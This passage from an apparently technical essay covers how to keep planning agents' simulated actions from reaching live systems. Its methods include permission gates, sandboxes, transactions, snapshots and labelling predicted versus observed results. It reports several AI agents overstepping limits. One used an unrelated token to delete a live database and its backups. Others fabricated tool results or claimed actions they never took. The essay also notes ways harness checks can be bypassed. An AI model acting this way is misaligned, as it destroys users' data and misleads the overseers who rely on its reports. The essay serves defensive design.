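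As written, though, the rule fails open. Like the earlier `send` function, it lets the cancellation through if the mode is misspelt, and a missing label has the same effect. The proposal does require the harness to refuse operations that nobody has classified, but this code doesn't do it. Reversing the test helps:

```
    if mode == "awake" or effect_class(call) == "pure":
        return call.run()
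```

If the code calls the stand-in after these lines, the worst a misspelt mode can do is prevent a real cancellation, which the customer can request again.

Anthropic lists six stages in Claude Code's dispatcher. The harness checks rules that forbid a call before it checks the current mode, so a designer can forbid `cancel_order` for a whole session in which the agent should only answer questions. The call then stays blocked even if the mode is wrong.

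### Wrong labels and the shell

The effect gate depends on labels that tool authors supply, and its proposer accepts that one wrong label can defeat it. If someone labelled `cancel_order` "pure", every simulated cancellation would reach the shop while other calls stayed blocked, and a test would miss the leak unless it simulated a cancellation.

According to eyesofish, Claude Code treats a tool as not read-only unless its author marks it read-only, and few authors do. A gate that relied on these labels would fail closed, but it would also block many harmless look-ups, and users would soon want to turn it off.

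No single label fits a shell tool, because the same tool runs both `git status`, which reports on a project, and `git push`, which publishes it. The harness therefore has to classify each command, and people keep finding commands it misclassifies. Besides the `touch` and `rm` fault, Anthropic (2026) fixed a flaw in August that could hide part of a command from the permission checks. In October and November it tightened the handling of `which`, a command that normally just reports where a program is stored, because the name can also refer to an alias or function that does something else.

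Checking a command's text doesn't work for some commands because the text doesn't show enough of what they will do. If a rule forbids writing to a folder, Claude Code can detect an ordinary command that writes there, but Anthropic acknowledges that a script the agent runs can still write to it. The command might be just `python tidy.py`, and its effects depend on the file's contents.

Claude Code currently has a second model, called the classifier, review shell commands during planning when that feature is available. If the classifier returns no verdict, the harness blocks the command, but the classifier can still approve a command it should have blocked. It mainly looks for commands that are dangerous or go beyond the user's request, and by default it allows ordinary file operations in the working directory, so a command approved during planning may change files. Anthropic says this kind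 of review doesn't guarantee safety.

Asking a person about every uncertain command would be stricter. Claude Code did that in plan mode for a few versions in July 2026, whenever bypass wasn't available, and then went back to the classifier. But when Ronacher first tried plan mode, it asked for approval so often that he never really used it. Constant interruptions can lead people to switch the gate off or approve everything, and then it no longer protects them.

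### When reading has effects

Some reads change things, though the April proposal treats an ordinary web look-up as pure and most plan modes let the agent read freely. Suppose the shop's confirmation email contains a link that cancels the order as soon as anyone opens it. An agent that follows the link to learn the cancellation terms will cancel the kettle order, although the harness will record only that a page was read.

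Reading can also disclose information, because the agent has to send something to get an answer. If it searches the web for "kettle delivery while we're away until the 14th", it tells the search company that the house is empty. On Windows, even opening a file on another computer may send that computer the user's login credentials. In August 2026, Anthropic blocked a type of file path that could cause this before the user had approved anything. Claude Code also now asks before it reads from a network location, even if the user has a rule that allows the read.

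Look-ups can also cost money. Ishikawa reports that, to prevent runaway loops, Claude Code now stops after 200 web searches in a session unless the user changes the limit. Planning makes such loops more likely because each option may need its own look-ups. If the agent equipping a kitchen paid a penny for live data at each of its 600 simulated calls, it would spend £6 before buying anything.

A "read" or "write" label is not enough, because the dispatcher also needs to know which outside services a call contacts, what customer data it sends and what it costs. It can then allow a price check at the kettle shop, refuse the same request to an unknown website, and stop when the planning budget runs out.

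### A planner that has no way to reach the shop

A designer can make all of the planner's calls fail instead of judging each one. The planner runs in its own process, without the shop's password or a network connection. It writes the chosen plan as data, and a second program that has the password carries out the plan after the customer agrees. If the planner issues a cancellation by mistake, it won't reach the shop, even if the cancellation is inside a script or the harness has the wrong mode recorded.

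The planner still needs live prices, so the designer has to add a go-between program that accepts only two kinds of request, one for an order's details and one for a product's price. If the program fetched any web address the planner gave it, the planner could open the cancellation link.

Claude Code's sandbox applies this idea to shell commands, but not to the whole planner. The operating system limits where the commands can write, and they have no network access by default. Since June 2026, users have also been able to stop commands from reading stored passwords and keys.

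Convenience features can weaken such a barrier. By default, according to Anthropic, the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and an existing rule or bypass mode may approve the retry without human review. Users have to turn on a strict setting to prevent this. Even then, a sandboxed command can delete the working directory because the agent needs write access to it, so a separate planner should work on a disposable copy.

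The separation also fails if the second program carries out every plan it receives, because writing a plan would then be the same as acting on it. The hand-over has to record which plan the customer approved, but it at least provides a single place to inspect.

### A predictor without tools or goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and want to keep the intelligence while removing as much of the other two as possible. Their main concern is that capable agents might pursue goals of their own, a much larger problem than a leaked cancellation, but the design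 is also relevant to leaks.

Such a system would receive a question like "If someone cancelled this order now, how likely is a refund of at least £35?" and return a number. It could evaluate a cancellation without writing a cancellation request. The learned networks in planners such as Dreamer already partly have this property, because the shop's software can't interpret their output. A language model prompted to act as a world model has less of it because it can also write tool calls, so a designer should at least run it on a server that doesn't check its output for them.

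The main drawback of this design is that the customer still needs something that can cancel the order. If a program asks the predictor to score several plans and then executes the best one, the two together form an agent, and simulated actions can again become real where they connect. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the predictor as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. If that estimate is too low, the guardrail lets the action through.

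In 2025 this was only a research plan. For an agent built now, the separate process gives much of the same protection against leaks without requiring a new kind of model.

### How far the comparison with REM atonia goes

REM atonia, the muscle paralysis that accompanies dreaming, suggests that the output is a good place to block simulated actions. Similarly, a dispatcher or a process without passwords can block a simulated cancellation and let the planning continue, whatever the agent believes about its situation.

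Sleep atonia is a less helpful comparison for timing. It lasts for minutes, throughout a period of REM sleep, and the sleeper doesn't need to act during that time. The shopping agent may look up a real price, simulate a cancellation and look up another real price within a second or two. The waking brain is a closer model because it can release a prepared movement almost at once.

An agent that uses one setting for a whole session can also lose that setting. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fault, fixed in August, in which some sessions that had ended in plan mode resumed outside it. If the mode changes during a check, the verdict may also arrive after the rules have changed. Claude Code now discards the verdict if the new mode wouldn't have triggered the check, and instead asks the user or refuses the action.

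Marking each call as simulated or real is safer than relying on one setting for the whole session. Several simulations can then run alongside a real look-up without sharing a setting. Qian and colleagues' *W* and *E* symbols are marks of this kind. The harness still has to treat a missing or unknown mark as "simulated", and a model that writes its own marks can write the wrong one, so the process without a password is still useful as a backup.

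Atonia is also a poor model of how a gate should fail. It works by actively inhibiting the motor neurons, so when the cells that do this die, as in RBD, movement gets through. Software can instead keep actions blocked when something fails. For example, if a cancellation needs a password that the planner doesn't have, the planner still won't have it after a crash.

Plan mode lifts its block on edits all at once, much as waking up restores control of nearly every muscle. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the whole session moves to a mode that allows edits, including edits that weren't in the plan. Users can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab, which normally switches modes, approves the plan if pressed while the approval question is on the screen.

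Claude Code has a narrower rule for actions that its classifier has blocked. According to Anthropic, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the permission normally covers that action once. A shopping agent could likewise treat the customer's "go ahead" as permission to cancel one order at the £5 fee the agent had quoted. If the shop then asked for £10, the agent would have to ask the customer again.

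## Rehearsing on live systems with dry runs, snapshots and undo

A world model may get the cancellation fee wrong, or predict that the shop will accept a cancellation it would refuse. Chen and Chen warn that an agent that trusts its own optimistic simulations may act when the conditions for an action don't hold, with unintended effects on real systems. They suggest checking with the environment first. An agent can do this by rehearsing on the real software or a copy of it. This usually gives better predictions than a world model, but the rehearsal itself can have real effects, which the designer has to prevent or reverse.

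### Stubs and dry runs

A stub stands in for a tool, accepting the same calls but returning an invented reply. *Tool Simulation*, from the documentation of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, describes how a designer can mark a function as simulated. The toolkit then never runs the function's code. A language model writes the reply instead, so no action reaches the live system and none has to be undone.

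The invented replies have to agree with one another. If the agent cancels the order for the grey kettle and then looks it up, the reply should show it as cancelled. Strands Agents lets tools share a record of earlier calls for this purpose. By default the record holds only 20 calls, so in a long rehearsal the cancelled order might show as active again.

Stubs can be convincing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), one language model imitated the results of coding tools, and another tried to tell the imitations from real results. Initially, the imitations passed as real 11.6% of the time. With more context, including a database of earlier calls and replies, they passed 49.5% of the time, about as often as if the judge were guessing. But a convincing reply can still be wrong. Fees of £5 and £10 look equally plausible, and a stub can't show which one the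 shop would charge.

In a dry run, the real service checks the request and reports what it would do, without doing it. For example, programmers use `git push --dry-run` to see what they would publish. If the kettle shop offered a dry run of a cancellation, the agent would learn the actual fee under the shop's rules.

The service has to support dry runs, and the result of one can go out of date, for example if the shop dispatches the kettle a minute later. An attempted dry run can also cancel the order for real if the agent adds `dry_run: true` to a request and the shop ignores options it doesn't recognise. A separate address that only gives quotes would be safer.

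Where no service offers a dry run, the designer can test plans on a copy of the system. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test for driving agents in a simulated city, suggests that agents rarely fail for lack of information and more often misjudge what a plan will do. It gives agents a tool that runs up to four plans to the end of the day on a copy of the city and reports how late the agent would be and how much it would spend under each. The copy contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and incidents it has already seen, so the tool can't account for an unexpected road closure.

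### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot records a system's state so that software can restore it after a rehearsal. Many systems save time and storage with copy-on-write, in which a copy shares its data with the original until one of them changes. *BranchBench* (2026) describes agents that use such copies, called branches, to try hypothetical actions on a database and choose the best. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often.

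A snapshot has to include everything the rehearsal affects. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's files but not its running programs leaves the two inconsistent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that restoring a shared file also erases any edits a colleague has made since the snapshot. Rehearsing on a branch avoids this because the rehearsal never changes the original.

A snapshot cannot undo an email, a payment or anything else that has left the system. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which the harness can always roll back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which the harness can restore only in part.

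Restoring the context alone creates a new danger, because the agent forgets what it has done. In *ACRFence* (2026), researchers restored an agent to a point just before an irreversible action it had already taken. The agent repeated the action in all ten of these trials and in none of the ten without a restore. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that the agent writes a slightly different request the second time, so a payment service may treat it as a new payment. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey covered provided any way to roll back.

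One remedy is to record completed effects and give the restored agent the saved reply instead of running the call again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes earlier systems that do this. The harness must keep the record outside the snapshot, or restoring the snapshot will erase it.

### Holding changes until commit

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Databases have used transactions for decades, and *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. If the finished task fails its checks, the software rolls back or compensates for the agent's actions.

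In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the harness makes local changes on a hidden copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox, releasing both only after checking the task as a whole. This check can catch problems that no single call reveals, such as an agent that reads a password in a log, summarises the log and sends the summary to a chat channel. Of 45 test tasks that would each have broken a rule, Cordon stopped all of them before commit, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14.

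Some tool calls can't be delayed, because the agent needs their real replies. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The software makes the reservations immediately but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the reservations and discards the email.

They compared this method with others in 500 trials where the software had to abandon the task, so the email should never have gone out.

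| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |

Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. Every method still delivered the emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything.

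Holding an action also keeps a planning agent from seeing its result. With Atomix, the agent learns only that the email is in a queue. If Atomix held the kettle cancellation in the same way, the agent wouldn't learn the real fee until the order was already cancelled. Commit can also fail partway. If the software has two emails to release and the second fails, it can't recall the first.

### Making up for an action afterwards

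A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of such actions in agents to sagas, a database technique from 1987, and describes two versions. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. The order matters because, if the shopping agent has spent the grey kettle's refund on the steel one, it must return the steel kettle before it can afford to buy the grey one back.

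Compensation rarely restores things exactly. The customer has still paid the £5 fee, and the grey kettle may have sold out. Compensation can also come too late to prevent harm, for example if the customer's rent payment bounces before the refund arrives. *Task-State Governance* (2026) warns against giving users the illusion that everything is reversible, and its undo screen marks the effects it can't undo.

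*GoEX* (2024) proposed that agents act first and people check afterwards, with an undo function and limits on the possible damage. Undo alone isn't enough, as the 400 emails in the comparison above show. Atomix and Cordon instead hold irreversible actions back until the checks are complete.

### Running a call before the agent chooses it

In speculative execution, the harness predicts the agent's next call and runs it early to save time. For example, while a customer is typing a message to the kettle shop, the harness might predict that the agent will need the customer's order and look it up. If the agent then requests the order, the result is ready. Otherwise, the harness discards the result.

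A wrongly guessed look-up mostly wastes work, although *Ghost Tool Calls* (2026) notes that it can also disclose private information for a plan the agent never follows. Guessing wrong about a cancellation is much worse because it has the same effect as an execution leak.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, tested the method in several settings. In chess, while one player was thinking, a quicker version of the same model guessed three likely moves, and the opponent began working out a reply to each. When the real move matched a guess, the opponent was already partway through its analysis. In an online shop, the guesser predicted the customer's message and the calls needed to answer it. This took two or three seconds, while a customer might type for 30.

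Even good guesses save less time than one might expect. Let *p* be the chance that at least one guess is right, *r* the average time of a real step and *s* the average time needed to guess. Under simplifying assumptions about these times, Ye and colleagues show that over a long task the share of time saved approaches

*p* / (1 + *p*) × *r* / (*r* + *s*).

The first part reflects a limit of the basic method. After a correct guess, the harness makes no new guess until the next step, so it can save time on at most every other step. Perfect, instant guesses would halve the running time. If half the guesses are right and guessing takes a quarter as long as the real step, the running time falls by about 27%.

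Guessing several steps ahead can save more, but each further guess depends on a predicted result. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents with a language world model. One model guesses the next action, the world model predicts its result, and the first model uses that prediction to guess the action after it. Meanwhile, the harness runs each guessed action on a private copy of the files. It keeps the actual result only if the main agent chooses the same action and the files that the action read haven't changed. The predicted result never counts as evidence. In 4,010 checked cases, the harness never kept a result it should have rejected, so the true rate of such errors is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence.

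Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Speculate with Memory* and allowed only read-only actions from a list. Their guesser improved as it built up a memory of earlier tasks.

| Study and setting | Correct guesses | Time saved | How the harness handles side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, chess | 54.7%, with three guesses per move | 19.5% | Discards analysis of moves that weren't played |
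| Ye and colleagues, online shop | 22% to 38% of calls | No overall figure | Discards wrong calls; the method requires them to be reversible |
| Ye and colleagues, Wikipedia search | Up to 46%, with three guesses | No overall figure | Only searches |
| Li and colleagues, web browsing | 19.8% without memory, 23.7% with it | No overall figure | Runs only read-only actions early |
| Li and colleagues, customer service | 12.7% without memory, 19.9% with it | No overall figure | Runs only read-only actions early |
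| Yu and colleagues, coding | 46% of next actions | About 21% to 26% | Uses private copies and blocks network messages |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues counted a guess only if every detail of the call matched, and they used GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model, to make the guesses. The chess result comes from only five runs. Still, at least half the guesses were wrong in nearly every setting, so wrong guesses are a normal part of the method.

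Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *SPECMEM* that running only high-confidence guesses doesn't prevent harm well when the guesses come from a user's past calls. A customer who cancelled one order last week may now want to cancel another, and the old request looks almost identical. In simulated streams of 400 calls, running every guess caused an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions. Requiring high confidence reduced this to 40. Waiting for confirmation before any call with irreversible effects reduced it to zero, which is guaranteed if those calls are labelled correctly, but delayed about 41 correct calls per stream.

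### Counting the unwanted effects

Suppose a harness makes 1,000 speculative calls a day, half of them wrong, and 1% of the wrong ones are irreversible. The expected number of unwanted lasting effects is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 a day,

or about 1,800 a year. These rates are illustrative. Better guessing helps only in proportion: if just a quarter of the guesses were wrong, there would still be 2.5 unwanted effects a day.

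Restricting speculation to reversible calls reduces the 5 irreversible calls made each day on wrong guesses to zero, if every label is correct. If the harness mislabels one irreversible call in ten as reversible, an average of one still gets through every two days. If irreversible calls are equally common among the correct guesses, the restriction prevents only 5 of those 500 calls from starting early.

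Reversible calls can still have lasting effects when the undo fails. If 100 of the other 495 wrong calls change something, and 1 in 100 undos fails, that adds one lasting effect a day. Running the calls on private copies avoids this because there is nothing to undo. *AOSpec* (2026), another system that speculates in isolated copies, excludes any call whose effects it can't isolate.

### When the test environment holds a live key

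All these methods can fail if a supposed test system is connected to a real one. In *The Sandbox Your Agent Didn't Notice Was Real*, Pan describes a team that rehearsed an agent's handling of overdue accounts. The test environment had a copy of the database, a mock card processor and made-up customers, but the email tool used the live key. A developer had switched to it for what was meant to be an afternoon, because the test version allowed only five emails an hour, and then forgot to switch back. Some of the test data also came from an old customer list. Three minutes after the rehearsal, a former customer replied to a real email about an overdue payment.

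The agent couldn't have noticed, because the key was hidden inside the tool and the call looked the same either way. Writing "test" in the tool's description wouldn't help much, since someone can copy the description to a live tool and forget to change it.

Software outside the model can check for this fault before each run. Pan recommends the first three of these checks, and his story suggests the fourth.

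- Have each tool declare the environments in which it may run, and refuse to start if a tool isn't approved for testing.
- Compare a fingerprint of each tool's key, computed so that it doesn't reveal the key, with a list of known test keys. Stop if a fingerprint isn't on the list.
- Exercise every tool while intercepting its outgoing traffic, and inspect the mail server, web address or database it tries to contact.
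- Search the test data for real people's addresses and account numbers.

When the team introduced such checks, they found two more live connections within a week. One had been posting to a real alerts channel unnoticed for months. This is one blogger's account of an unnamed team, so we can't tell from it how common the fault is.

Checking the tools' own keys isn't enough if the agent can find others. In April 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS ran into a credentials problem in a test environment. It found an unrelated access token and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume, so the same call deleted them too. The hosting company later helped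 resolve the problem. This was overreach rather than an execution leak, but a leaked deletion could have used the same token.

Before a run, the designer should search the agent's files and settings for keys to live systems, and give the test environment its own account whose tokens can't reach live data. Backups should be stored separately, under credentials the agent can't use, or a single mistaken call can destroy both the data and its backups.

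## Keeping predicted results apart from observed ones before acting

Result confusion can occur even if a gate stops every simulated cancellation from reaching the shop. An agent that mistakes the world model's predicted reply for the shop's actual reply may then buy the steel kettle, and the gate will allow the purchase because the agent intended it as a real action. People can also mistake something they imagined for something that happened, and psychologists have studied how they usually avoid this.

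### How people tell imagination from perception

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described reality monitoring, which is how people decide whether they perceived or imagined something they remember. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises the theory that Johnson and others went on to develop, in which people infer a memory's source from clues because the memory has no label that gives it. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, while imagined ones have more traces of the mental work that produced them.

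People can also confuse perception with imagination while they are looking at something. In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. All of them took the pictures for their own imagination.

Experiments like Perky's are hard to repeat with the same people, because anyone who suspects that real pictures may appear starts looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore relied on only one trial per participant. About 270 people looked at flickering noise on a screen and imagined stripes tilted at a particular angle. On the last trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared, and the researchers asked participants whether they had seen real stripes or only imagined them. When the real stripes matched the imagined ones,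 41% of people said they were real, compared with 25% when the two were at right angles.

If the brain simply discounted whatever it meant to imagine, matching stripes should have seemed less real. Dijkstra and Fleming think that the brain instead adds the two signals together and compares the total with a threshold. With *p* for the strength of perception, *i* for the strength of matching imagery and *θ* for the threshold, a person judges the stripes real when

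*p* + *i* > *θ*.

On this account, imagery strong enough to cross the threshold would seem real even with nothing on the screen. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 339 people no stripes. Those who wrongly reported real stripes had rated their imagery as more vivid than did those who answered correctly.

Nadine Dijkstra and others then looked for the combined signal in the brain. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), they scanned people who were trying to detect faint stripes while imagining some. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, an area that helps recognise objects and faces, predicted on which trials people would confuse imagery with perception. The researchers think that the anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, helps compare this activity with a threshold. The study had only 26 participants, according to Live Science's *Strikingly simple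 'dial' in the brain*, and it didn't show that the activity causes people's judgements of what is real. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that Dijkstra plans to test this by stimulating the fusiform gyrus to see whether things seem more or less real.

People don't seem to notice when they mistake something they imagined for something they saw. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* describes two experiments in which participants reported whether they saw a pattern and rated their confidence. Imagining the pattern made them more likely to report seeing it, but didn't make them less confident in those reports. In one experiment, it made them more confident.

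Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) point out in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that the brain could avoid confusing imagination with perception by using a separate system for each, but the imagination system would need its own copy of everything perception has learned about the world. Using the same system for both is more efficient, but then no single clue always tells them apart. Detail is an unreliable clue because imagination can also be rich in detail. A sense of control is unreliable too, because some images come to mind unbidden and people also control what they attend to.

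A language model that both acts and predicts saves effort in the same way, but its predictions aren't fainter than its observations. A predicted refund of £35 has the same characters as a real one, so the agent lacks even the imperfect clue that people rely on. However, its harness can label each result as predicted or observed when it arrives, which human memory apparently doesn't do.

### Agents that write their own observations

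Many early agents used ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and observing. All three appeared in one stream of text. The model wrote a thought and an action, and the harness was supposed to run the action and add the tool's reply after the word "Observation".

If nothing stopped it, the model would often write the observation too, because it was predicting the text that came next. In its examples, an action was followed by the word "Observation" and then a plausible reply. Designers therefore made "Observation" a stop sequence, a piece of text at which the server stops generating. The harness then ran the tool and inserted the real reply.

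If a harness has no stop sequence, the model can invent a tool's result and base its final answer on it. In one set of tests with Gurram's harness, which had no stop sequence, commercial models finished 469 runs without calling a tool. In all but seven of those runs, a single output contained both a tool request and the final answer. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with native function calling, which handles tool requests separately from ordinary text. A designer could therefore prevent much of the fabrication without changing the model.

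Gurram also checked whether the models invented results because the tools in the tests were simulated. Four models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and then with real ones. They gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real tools. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### When an expected result never happened

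An agent can also go wrong after really calling a tool, by assuming that the call worked. In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to his account in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed and tried to move the files into it one at a time.

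On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each of Gupta's files took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, so only the last survived. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the move, and it tried to recover the files from that folder, which had never existed.

This was result confusion, although the agent hadn't run a separate simulation. It expected the command to create a folder and treated that expectation as an observation. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have revealed the mistake.

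In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made the tools fail in nine ways to measure how the agents responded. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of 2,100 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model.

How often agents fabricated answers depended more on the kind of failure than on the model. When an agent lacked permission to read data, it usually admitted that it couldn't get the data, but it fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data without an error message, the rate rose to 38.3%. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

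An agent that adds up half a table is using data it really observed, so these figures don't measure how often agents mistake predicted results for observed ones. But the agents in the study mostly took plausible data at face value, and in 91% of the runs where a tool had returned partial or garbled data, they asked for it again at most once. This suggests why an agent could easily accept a predicted reply as real, since world models are designed to produce plausible output.

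Telling an agent to be honest helps only when the agent can see that something is wrong. When Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report missing data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but stayed at about 40% with partial data. Reasoning before acting seemed to help more, since removing that step raised the overall rate to 25.6%.

### What agents do with a simulator

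Agents can also misuse correct predictions. Qian and colleagues gave nine models a simulator they could call at any time and tested them on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in a puzzle game. The table shows how often each model used the simulator at least once, and its average success with and without access to the simulator.

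| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

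Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, and the two that improved gained only one or two percentage points. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so wrong predictions can't explain the losses. Requiring agents to simulate before every action lowered average success further. Newer models may well do better, but these results show that accurate predictions alone aren't enough to improve an agent's performance.

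Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the agents' failures. Agents often kept replanning without making progress, repeated the same actions or misinterpreted the simulator's output. Tasks with more simulator calls also tended to end in failure, although agents may have called the simulator more often when a task was hard.

The same models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it. Models that did use it often wrote vague requests and got back ambiguous pictures, which made their reasoning more confused. They also tended to simulate only their initial guess, and simulating a wrong guess can make it look right. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and choosing the one that best fits what the agent has observed.

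The way an agent stores results may add to the confusion. In the study's equations, the history includes each action and the state that followed, but not whether that state was real or simulated. The study's algorithm also records the symbol *W* for the world model or *E* for the real environment. Without that symbol, an agent that had simulated two steps across the ice could conclude from its history that it had taken them. The study doesn't report how many failures happened this way, but keeping the symbol adds little to each record.

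### A procedure for keeping them apart

A designer can build the separation into the harness with four rules.

1. Only the harness writes observations. The model can write a prediction, but nothing it writes counts as a tool's reply.
2. The harness labels every result as predicted or observed, and records which program produced it and when.
3. When the agent commits to a plan, the harness checks the plan's preconditions again against the real state.
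4. After each real step, the harness compares the observed result with the predicted one and stops if they differ in a way that affects the plan.

For the first rule, a stop sequence or native function calling keeps the model from writing a reply where the harness should insert one. The harness also needs to store observations in a separate field that the model can't write to, because if the label were just the word "observed", the model could write it itself.

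Labels also have to carry over to anything the agent infers from a result. When the customer in the kettle example asks about switching, the harness's record might look like this.

| Fact | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the grey kettle's order | Active | Observed, from the shop at 10:01 |
| Price of the steel kettle | £52 | Observed, from the shop at 10:02 |
| Refund after cancelling | £35 | Predicted by the world model |
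| Extra cost of switching | £17 | Predicted, because it depends on the refund |
| Status of the order after cancelling | Cancelled | Predicted by the world model |

The £17 is based partly on a real price, but it is still a prediction because the refund is predicted. The agent should tell the customer that switching "would cost about £17". If the harness later shortens the conversation, the harness should copy the labels into the summary.

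The labels let the harness check what the agent claims. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, distinguishes two false claims that would sound the same to a customer. An agent may claim that it finished a task when the evidence shows it didn't, or claim an action that doesn't appear in the record. If the shopping agent reports a cancellation, the harness can look for a real call to the shop and a reply that confirms it, and a prediction would satisfy neither check. The labels can't show whether the agent is right about its surroundings as a whole, because a reply from a test copy of the shop would also count as observed.

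### Checking again at commit

Observations go out of date. If the customer says "go ahead" six hours after the agent looked up the order, the shop may already have dispatched the grey kettle, raised the fee or sold the last steel kettle. Each plan should therefore list the facts it depends on, and the harness should look them up again before the first real step.

Even then, something could change between the check and the cancellation. It is safest for the shop to do both at once, by accepting a request to cancel only if the kettle hasn't shipped and the fee is no more than £5. If the shop doesn't offer this, the harness can cancel as soon as possible after the check and examine the reply.

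Some preconditions depend on earlier steps in the plan. The agent should buy the steel kettle only if the grey one's order is cancelled, so the harness should refuse the purchase until the cancellation is labelled "observed". This rule would prevent the customer from paying for two kettles. In Gupta's case, the same rule would have blocked the first file move until the agent had confirmed that the new folder existed.

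### Comparing predictions with results

Agents don't reliably notice when a result differs from what they asked for. In another of Gurram's experiments, software secretly changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, such as replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. Seven models, most of them now old, did the same tasks with and without the change. They got 516 tasks right without the change, but got 286 of those wrong with it. In more than half of those failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct detail.

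The harness can catch such a mistake by comparing a few specific facts. If the agent asked about London, the reply should concern London. If the plan predicted a £35 refund and the shop refunds £30, the harness should pause. For a table, the harness can compare the number of rows received with the row count the database reports. This would expose partial data, which a label alone would not reveal because the data did come from the database.

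Ordinary code seems to separate predicted results from observed ones better than a second model's opinion does. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model judge whether an agent's final answer was invented. It made 118 objections, of which 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. They then relied mainly on code that checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Combined with a model that monitored the run for problems, this check reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

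The improvement was much smaller for partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitoring began after a visible error and partial data usually produced none. In a planning agent, this kind of check can also fail if the world model's output is stored with the tools' output, since a predicted refund of £35 will then pass as a value that came from a tool. The code must therefore count only results labelled as observed.

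### How prediction errors add up

Comparing after every step matters more as plans get longer. If each predicted step is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps are right is

*q*^*n*.

If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right (*q* = 0.95), the chance that all the predictions in a ten-step plan (*n* = 10) are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For a 20-step plan, it falls to about 36%. For a 90% chance that all ten predictions in a ten-step plan are right, each would need to be right about 99% of the time.

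The 95% figure is only an example. Prediction errors, like leaks, may cluster. A world model that has learned one shop's refund rules incorrectly will make most of its mistakes in plans for that shop. One mistake can also lead to others within a single rollout.

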